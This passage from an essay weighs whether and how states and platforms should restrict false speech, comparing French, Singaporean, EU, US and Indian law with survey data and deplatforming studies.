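Aird treats a government as a single actor, but its parts can have different interests. A minister has an obvious motive to suppress a story about her own travel expenses, while a judge with a secure post and no connection to her does not. The judge also has to hear the other side and give reasons that a higher court can reject. The Taipei court that dismissed the case over the vice president's speech was part of the state, but it ruled against the foreign ministry's wishes.

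The fourth premise therefore applies less fully to courts, which do best with claims that evidence can settle, such as the location of a polling station. They are less able to judge whether a true report about vaccines is misleading, since a judge knows only as much epidemiology as the witnesses tell her. They are also slow, and no court could hear a separate case for each of the roughly 134,000 fact-check labels that Meta attached in the European Union on an average day in 2025. Since most of those labels were copies, a court might in principle rule once on a claim and let software apply the ruling, but a mistaken ruling would then spread just as widely.

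An independent regulator could work faster and employ scientists. Its independence would depend on who appointed its members and who could cut its budget, and the closure of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting shows that an extra layer between politicians and broadcasters can offer little protection. A regulator with the power to hide information would also be harder to supervise than a broadcaster, because the public could not see what it had hidden. To reduce this problem, it could keep a public archive of everything it removed, with its reasons, as a court keeps a record of excluded evidence. Researchers and journalists could then look for errors, although anyone determined to find the rumours could also find them there.

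Independence answers only the worry about motives. An honest judge still could not foresee every spillover or know what each reader wanted to learn.

### What Americans say they want

Surveys suggest that the American public is divided. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* (2025) reports a survey of 5,123 adults in February and March 2025. Respondents chose whether the government should take steps to restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, or whether freedom of information should be protected, even if false information can be published. They also answered a parallel question about technology companies. The table shows the share who favoured restriction, counting those who lean towards a party as its supporters.

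| | Government, 2023 | Government, 2025 | Companies, 2023 | Companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 51% | 65% | 60% |
| Democrats | 70% | 58% | 81% | 73% |
| Republicans | 39% | 43% | about 47% | 47% |

Democrats' support for government restrictions was highest in surveys taken while Joe Biden was president and lowest in those taken under Donald Trump. Republican support fell after Biden took office. We would expect this if many people were considering who would hold the power as well as the principle. It is also some evidence for Aird's fourth premise, since people seem to trust the controller less when the other party is in charge.

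The question describes the information as false but leaves out who should decide that. "Take steps" could mean anything from a label to a criminal penalty, so the 51% may include people who would oppose most of the measures a government might adopt. A question about a different subject can produce much more agreement. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which majorities of both parties wanted more rules for how these companies do business, including age checks, but that is not evidence of support for restricting false claims.

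People also seem to distrust the companies they want action from. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans think social media firms have too much political power. If opinion had not changed since the 2025 survey, at least three in ten must have held that view while also wanting technology companies to restrict false information. An earlier Pew report, *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* (2026), found that substantial shares of adults think the government and social media companies deliberately keep news from the public. People who believe this may take a post's removal as a sign that the post was true.

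### Whether a vote counts as consultation

Suppose that 60% of voters in a referendum approve a law that requires platforms to hide false claims about vaccines. On a literal reading of Ahlstrom-Vij's second condition, the law is not paternalistic towards anyone who had a vote, because the state asked them all whether it should interfere. That is an odd result for someone who voted no, because interfering after she refused seems to show her less respect than interfering without asking her.

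Bullock's account of the condition handles this case better. On her view, paternalism means failing to treat people as the authority on whether anyone should interfere with them at all. By that test, the law is still paternalistic towards the 40% who opposed it. The other 60% are more like a man who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes. He may resent it later, but the friend is doing what he asked.

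Most laws have even less consent behind them. In a general election, people vote for a party because of its policies on tax or housing, and they may never have heard of its plans for misinformation. People must also be able to withdraw their consent, and voters cannot sensibly reconsider a policy if they cannot find out what it has hidden from them. A law that kept criticism of itself from the public would therefore undermine the consent it relied on.

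Democracies often overrule minorities. People who vote against a tax still have to pay it, and few people call this paternalism, because the tax funds things that benefit others too. A majority may likewise bind a minority to a rule that protects other people from infection, but it has much less claim to decide, for the minority's own good, which arguments they may read at home.

An opt-out would protect the minority from being controlled for their own good. Platforms could hide the false claims by default and let any adult switch the filter off. The 60% would get the protection they voted for, and the 40% could still judge for themselves. But the people who see the most misinformation would probably be the first to opt out. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to dubious links. If only they had opted out, a perfect filter would have protected the other 99% completely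 but prevented just a fifth of all exposures. A paternalist would consider this a serious failure because the filter would miss the people who most need it. A defender of self-reliance would answer that these people have shown most clearly that they don't want it.

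## Laws and platform rules against false speech

Someone who switches off a filter is choosing what to believe, but she also votes, and her neighbours live under the government she helps to elect. If a lie decides the election, it harms people who never believed it. A state can therefore have a reason to act against lies other than saving people from their own mistakes. Scanlon's original principle would still rule out this reason, but ordinary laws against fraud and libel don't follow that principle either.

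### Lies and a shared decision

A political theorist has recently built a defence of regulation on this idea, drawing on Arendt's "Truth and Politics" and on the work of Seana Shiffrin. In outline:

1. Free speech matters to a democracy because it gives citizens an equal part in decisions that bind them all.
2. It therefore protects opinions in Arendt's sense, even mistaken ones.
3. A lie has no such claim to protection, because the liar does not hold the view that the lie expresses.
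4. People have to rely on one another for information in order to think, as Shiffrin argues, so a liar also interferes with other citizens' part in the decision.
5. A democracy may therefore restrict disinformation without giving up free speech, and may even have a duty to do so.

Politicians often exaggerate things they know to be more complicated, and the theorist does not want to ban this "toxic persuasion". A candidate with a long record on women's rights may say that a vote for her is a vote for gender equality. This is an overstatement, but it has some basis, and voters can expect her to answer questions about it. During Taiwan's referendum campaign on same-sex marriage, by contrast, opponents claimed without any basis that a new law would stop people from calling their parents "mom" and "dad". People who spread disinformation tend to make such baseless claims, refuse to justify them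 and tell their audience to trust nobody else.

Because regulators cannot see a speaker's intent, the theorist proposes two procedures. A platform or regulator may remove material that is plainly manipulative, such as a doctored video, an invented headline or posts from a group of fake accounts repeating the same text. If a claim is baseless but shows no such signs of manipulation, someone has to study how the speaker behaves over time. That is slow and could frighten people into silence, so it would apply only to prominent accounts, widely shared posts and important events. The theorist accepts that much disinformation would be missed, in order to protect honest speakers.

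The proposal has further safeguards. People who share a falsehood unknowingly would face no penalty and keep their accounts. Platforms might report every removal to an independent committee each month, and the public could read the reports. Someone other than the original decision-maker would hear appeals.

Looking for doctored videos and fake accounts is the stronger half of the proposal, because investigators can do it without knowing what anyone believes. But the manipulation they find may not involve a false claim. Fake accounts can also spread a true story, in which case the reason to remove them is that they deceive people about how many others support it.

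Studying a speaker's behaviour is a less reliable way to identify liars, since sincere fanatics also lack evidence, dodge questions and tell their followers to ignore the press. Suppose 100 liars and 900 believers run prominent accounts that make baseless claims. If 80% of the liars and 30% of the believers behave in these ways, investigators will accuse 80 liars and 270 believers, so more than three in four of the accused will be sincere.

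### A sincere aunt and a laboratory leak

If the worried aunt forwards the rumour about Taiwan's president with an invented headline, a platform may delete her post but may not punish her. This is humane, but it is hard to square with the argument that the liar's post had no claim to protection because it did not express the liar's view. The aunt believes the story, so her post does express her view. The best reply is that she loses only a forged piece of evidence, since nobody may delete a post in which she simply says that the country's leaders would flee.

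A claim that officials call false may also turn out to be worth considering. In February 2021 Facebook, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, began removing posts that said Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when President Biden ordered a new intelligence review of the virus's origins. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. A virus that escapes from a laboratory need not be man-made, but a rule against saying the virus was man-made can easily discourage people from discussing a leak.

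The theorist's main rule works well in this case, because someone who sincerely suspected a leak would show no signs of manipulation. But the theorist also allows that a state might remove every falsehood about Covid-19 for public safety, even those people sincerely believe, while admitting that this would harm democracy and need its own justification. Such an exception is a problem because officials are most tempted to use it early in an emergency, when they are least likely to know what is true.

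### Who decides that a claim is false

A French law of December 2018 lets a candidate, a party, a prosecutor or anyone else with an interest in the matter ask a judge to stop a claim from spreading during roughly the three months before a national vote. The claim must be inaccurate or misleading about a fact and likely to distort the vote, and someone must be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The judge has 48 hours to rule. The deputy Moutchou (2018) proposed a right of appeal in *Amendement n° 25 (Rect)*, and the appeal court also has 48 hours. France's Constitutional Council approved the law only for claims that are "manifestly" false or misleading, according to the Centre de Recherche de l’École des Officiers de la Gendarmerie Nationale, a police research centre. The one-year prison term in *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (2018),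 as printed in the *Journal officiel*, is for breaches of article L. 163-1, which requires large platforms to disclose who pays to promote political content, so it does not cover people who spread false claims.

These conditions protect against abuse of the law but also make it hard to use. In 2019 opposition politicians invoked it against the interior minister, who had tweeted that people had attacked a Paris hospital, assaulted its staff and wounded a police officer. Demonstrators had entered the hospital grounds but had not attacked the hospital. *Fake News* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Seban & Associés, recounts that the judge considered each condition and refused the request because the minister had exaggerated a real event and nobody had shown that bots were spreading the tweet.

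Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), a French government bill of July 2026 against foreign interference, uses almost the same definition but would put it in the general law on online services instead of the electoral code. According to the impact study on the Sénat's website, existing law is too weak to get such content removed quickly.

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (2019, Singapore Statutes Online) lets any minister order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. The person who posted the statement can leave it up but must add the government's notice, even if they believed what they wrote. Ignoring the order can bring a fine of S$20,000 and a year in prison. Anyone who spreads a harmful falsehood and has reason to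 know it is false can go to prison for five years.

A person who objects must first ask the minister to reconsider, and the order usually stays in force until the dispute is over. The High Court can then set the order aside only if the person did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or not a statement of fact, or if it is technically impossible to comply. Nobody can appeal on the ground that the correction is unnecessary.

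Singapore's definitions are also broad. In the revised edition on Singapore Statutes Online, a statement is false if it is misleading, even if only in part or because of its context, and the public interest includes preventing a loss of confidence in the government. An accurate headline about a doctor who died after a vaccination could therefore count as false in Singapore, although it would almost certainly not meet France's standard of being manifestly false.

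The European Union avoids ruling on individual claims, and its Digital Services Act of 2022 does not make false statements illegal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services endanger elections, public debate or public health, among other things, and must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Users can appeal the removal of a post to the platform and then to an outside body. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate public database of advertisements and withholding data from researchers. None of these charges required officials to decide whether any post was true. But the duty to reduce risks is vague, and a platform that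 fears a fine may remove more than the Commission could lawfully demand.

The United States comes close to ruling out general laws against false speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting in 2007 that he had won the Medal of Honor. He had not, and the Stolen Valor Act made this lie a crime even if the liar gained nothing. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the Act unconstitutional. Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, feared "an endless list of subjects" on which the government could punish lies. He preferred to answer false speech with true speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*. Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but applied a less strict test. Samuel Alito, who dissented, saw no valuable speech at risk and pointed out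 that Alvarez's lawyer could not name any truthful speech the Act would deter. Congress later passed a narrower Act, which punishes people who lie about medals to obtain money or other benefits.

American law punishes many other lies, and Pearlstein (2022), in *Democracy Harms and the First Amendment*, cites perjury, impersonating an official and more than 100 federal statutes against false statements on matters that concern federal agencies. She thinks such laws protect democratic institutions as well as individual victims, and that the same reasoning could support prosecuting a disinformation campaign about vote counts. But she wants the government to prove that a restriction is necessary, which courts have not consistently required. Dawood (2025), in *First Amendment Governance*, also considers a narrow ban on false election speech.

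Lies about how to vote are the clearest candidate for such a ban. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message, and people sent such texts from at least 4,900 phone numbers. A jury convicted Mackey under an old civil rights law in 2023. An appeals court reversed the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy, so it did not decide how far the Constitution protects this kind of lie.

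| | Who decides | How fast | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | A judge | Within 48 hours | An order to stop the spread | Appeal court, within 48 hours |
| Singapore | Any minister | Sometimes the same day | Prison or a fine for ignoring an order | To the minister, then to the High Court on narrow grounds |
| EU | Platforms assess risks and the Commission supervises them | Yearly assessments | Up to 6% of a platform's turnover | Users to an outside body, platforms to the EU's courts |
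| United States | Courts, for particular lies such as fraud and perjury | No general deadline | Depends on the offence | Ordinary appeals |

### A government judging claims about itself

In April 2023, the Indian government amended its internet rules so that its own fact-check unit could label claims about "any business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading. Platforms then had to make reasonable efforts not to host those claims, or risk losing their "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what their users post. The political comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the rule.

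Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed on every aspect of the case in January 2024. Gautam Patel thought the rule made the government the judge of its own affairs. The Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* reports that he called "misleading" an entirely subjective term and worried that platforms would remove lawful posts to keep their legal protection. Neela Gokhale replied that users could still go to court, that the rule applied only to people who knowingly shared falsehoods, and that nobody should presume officials were biased just because the government had appointed them.

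A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel that September. In the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024), he held that free speech does not include a "right to the truth" that the state must enforce by keeping false information from citizens. He pointed out that the government was the aggrieved party in any dispute over claims about itself, and he did not think access to the courts made up for this. He also found it arbitrary that the same sentence could be lawful in a newspaper and forbidden online.

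An example illustrates Patel's worry about platforms. Suppose a post earns a platform ten cents, and hosting it carries a 1% risk of a $100 loss. The expected loss is a dollar, so the platform does better to delete the post, even if its lawyers think it is 99% likely to be lawful. Nobody has ordered the deletion, so the user has no official decision to appeal against.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the ruling while it hears the government's appeal, although the chief justice said that false content online could be dangerous. The unit therefore cannot start work under the amended rule, according to one of the challengers in Moneylife's *Fact Check Unit Row* (2026). The government can still publicly dispute what its critics say. Another official fact-check unit, in the Press Information Bureau, did this in June 2026 over claims about a minister's visit, according to a party's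 account recorded in a Delhi High Court order (2026). Such a statement does not affect a platform's legal protection, so the original claim can stay online for readers to compare with it.

### What removal does to reach and to belief

Bans can reduce the spread of falsehoods on the site that imposes them. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation then circulated less on Twitter, including among people who had followed the banned accounts. But other heavy sharers left at about the same time, and the dispute over the election was ending, so the bans probably explain only part of the decrease. Facebook's rules against vaccine misinformation achieved less. David Broniatowski and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, but overall engagement with such content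 did not decrease.

Some of the speech that one platform restricts turns up on another. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed a forum of Donald Trump's supporters that moved to its own website after Reddit restricted it. The forum became much less active, but its language became more hostile. Zeve Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found that when Twitter blocked people from sharing some of Trump's posts, those posts spread further on other platforms than the ones it left alone. The blocked posts may have been the ones that would have spread furthest anyway.

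A ban can reduce the total views of a speaker's false posts while the keenest followers see more of them. Suppose a banned speaker had a million followers who each saw one false post a day. If 5% of them follow the speaker to a new site, where false posts are three times as frequent, daily views fall from a million to 150,000. But each of the remaining 50,000 followers sees three false posts a day instead of one, with fewer people around to disagree.

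The effects of a ban may also fade. The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022. Marcel Caesmann and colleagues (2024) found that Twitter users who had interacted with these outlets became less pro-Russian in their posts, but only for about two weeks. Other propagandists seem to have made up for the lost content by posting more.

All these studies measure what people post or see, and changing that does not necessarily change what they believe. The 2020 experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram had no measurable effect on attitudes. Tiago Ventura and colleagues ran a comparable experiment before Brazil's 2022 election, in which some people stopped opening images and videos on WhatsApp for three weeks. These people remembered seeing fewer false rumours, but their beliefs about which rumours were true became no more accurate.

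Neither experiment can show what would happen if a false story never reached anyone. Participants still talked to friends who had seen the usual rumours, and most had formed their political views long before the experiments. But the results weaken the case for removing false stories, even to protect people other than their readers, because a story that does not change its readers' beliefs cannot change how they vote.

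### Who gets the orders

By 1 July 2026, Singapore's ministers had issued 146 correction directions under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) but had not ordered anyone to stop communicating a statement, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). Of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023, 21 concerned Covid-19. The reliance on corrections suggests some restraint, since readers can still see the disputed statement next to the government's reply. The first four cases, all in late 2019, are less reassuring because they involved opposition politicians, an opposition party or critics of the government.

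The independent news site The Online Citizen had received 24 correction directions in six years and challenged three of them in court, according to a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026). The ministry considers the site a persistent source of falsehoods, but the count could also mean that ministers often object to the site's criticism. The site received another order in March 2026, over an article about parliamentary answers and patterns of enforcement. The editors complied but replied in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) that they had drawn inferences from the government's actions. Treating an inference about a minister's motives as a statement of fact would allow the minister to correct an opinion.

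Penalties for repeated offences go beyond corrections. The site may not earn money from pages under a formal government warning, and in June 2026 the ministry extended the warning to its alternative website. Publishers must also pay for any corrections that a minister orders them to print in newspapers. Member of parliament Gerald Giam asked how the ministry would keep this from becoming "a way to financially penalise online platforms", according to the MDDI record of the question. In 2025 the MDDI ordered a block on East Asia Forum, an academic website based in Australia, because it had not posted a correction to an article about Singapore's new prime minister.

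Singapore's courts have rarely overruled ministers under Pofma. Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* reports that in the law's first five years, the courts dismissed six challenges and partly allowed one, brought by the opposition Singapore Democratic Party. The government then issued a new order against the party. So few successes could mean that ministers choose their cases carefully, or that the grounds for appeal are too narrow.

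Other governments have used criminal penalties. In 2020 the Committee to Protect Journalists counted 34 journalists imprisoned worldwide on charges of spreading false news. Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for "false information" about its armed forces soon after it invaded Ukraine, and in 2023 a court sentenced the journalist Maria Ponomarenko to six years for a post about the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol. Such cases are a poor guide to what a French judge would do, but in Hungary, an EU member, police detained an opposition supporter in May 2020 over a Facebook post, under a law against spreading alarm during the pandemic. They released him without charge, though other people who heard about the arrest may have decided to post less. This chilling effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the articles that editors decided not to publish.

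The theorist who defends regulation accepts that it can damage free expression where oversight is weak, and does not think every democracy must adopt it. To the objection that politicians misuse the term "disinformation", the theorist replies that they also misuse "free speech", and that a clear definition of disinformation helps citizens object when a government applies the word to its critics. The definition helps only if someone independent applies it. Singapore's law lacks several of the proposed safeguards, since a minister makes the decision, sincere speakers can receive orders, and orders normally take effect before a judge reviews them.

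### Pressure without a law

A government can also get posts removed without passing a law, by pressuring the companies that host them. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. A trial judge and an appeal court largely agreed with them. In 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeal court's ruling without deciding whether officials had broken the law, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused them harm. In another case that year, the justices held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

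President Trump condemned the previous administration's conduct on his first day back in office, so by 2025 the defendants largely agreed with the people suing them. Two of the original plaintiffs had taken jobs in the government. The two sides settled in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General and two agencies from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress lawful posts. The ban lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. The agencies may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they do not attach a threat. One of the agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ran the Rumor Control website in 2020, and the decree would not stop it from doing so again.

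In settling Missouri v. Biden, the parties agreed that nobody should read the decree as an admission about the facts or the law. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, nevertheless announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026).

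Official pressure on technology companies has continued under Trump. In October 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, said that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after her department demanded it. Later that month Facebook removed a group that shared such sightings in Chicago, also after the department contacted it. Officials said that the reports endangered officers. Many of the reports may have been accurate, so these removals had little to do with misinformation. But they illustrate a risk in trusting one administration to talk privately to platforms, because the next may make different requests.

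In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act. It accused them of trying to make American platforms censor Americans. European officials answered that the EU has the right to make its own laws for companies that operate there.

### The cost of leaving lies alone

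Supporters of regulation think that critics who warn of its dangers overlook the dangers of doing nothing. *Disinformation, Misinformation, and Democracy* (Krotoszynski, Koltay and Garden, 2025) gives several examples. During the pandemic, people spread stories that Covid-19 vaccines contained tracking chips or made young women sterile. In 2016 people spread a rumour, known as "Pizzagate", that Hillary Clinton was running a child sex-trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington. Major newspapers and broadcasters reported that it was false, but 46% of Trump's voters still told pollsters they believed she was involved. A man from North Carolina fired a gun in the restaurant while trying to rescue the children he believed were held there.

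The vaccine example supports removal less than it seems to, because fact-checkers had not flagged the Facebook links that did most to discourage Americans from getting vaccinated. A law limited to manifest falsehoods would leave nearly all of that effect in place.

Pizzagate is a better example, because the story was false and accused identifiable people of a terrible crime. But American courts could already hear a libel claim, and libel law does not require a general power over false speech. The weakness of libel law is that a case can take years. Under a law like France's, a judge could act in two days, but the French law applies only to artificial or automated campaigns, and many people who shared the rumour seem to have been sincere.

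Krotoszynski and colleagues also suggest that disinformation may have changed the result of the Brexit referendum. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so falsehoods would have had to switch a net of nearly 2% of all voters to Leave. An effect of that size is possible, and an experiment could easily miss it, but the close result isn't evidence that it occurred. Krotoszynski and colleagues also see a problem that no regulator can easily solve, because much of the false information came from British politicians, including a future prime minister, and a law against political lies might have to rely on such people to enforce it.

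The French impact study gives Romania as its example. In December 2024 the country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. More than nine million people had voted. Defenders of regulation can argue that removing fake accounts during the campaign would have been far milder than annulling the vote. But nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed, and the authorities later barred Georgescu from standing in the repeat election.
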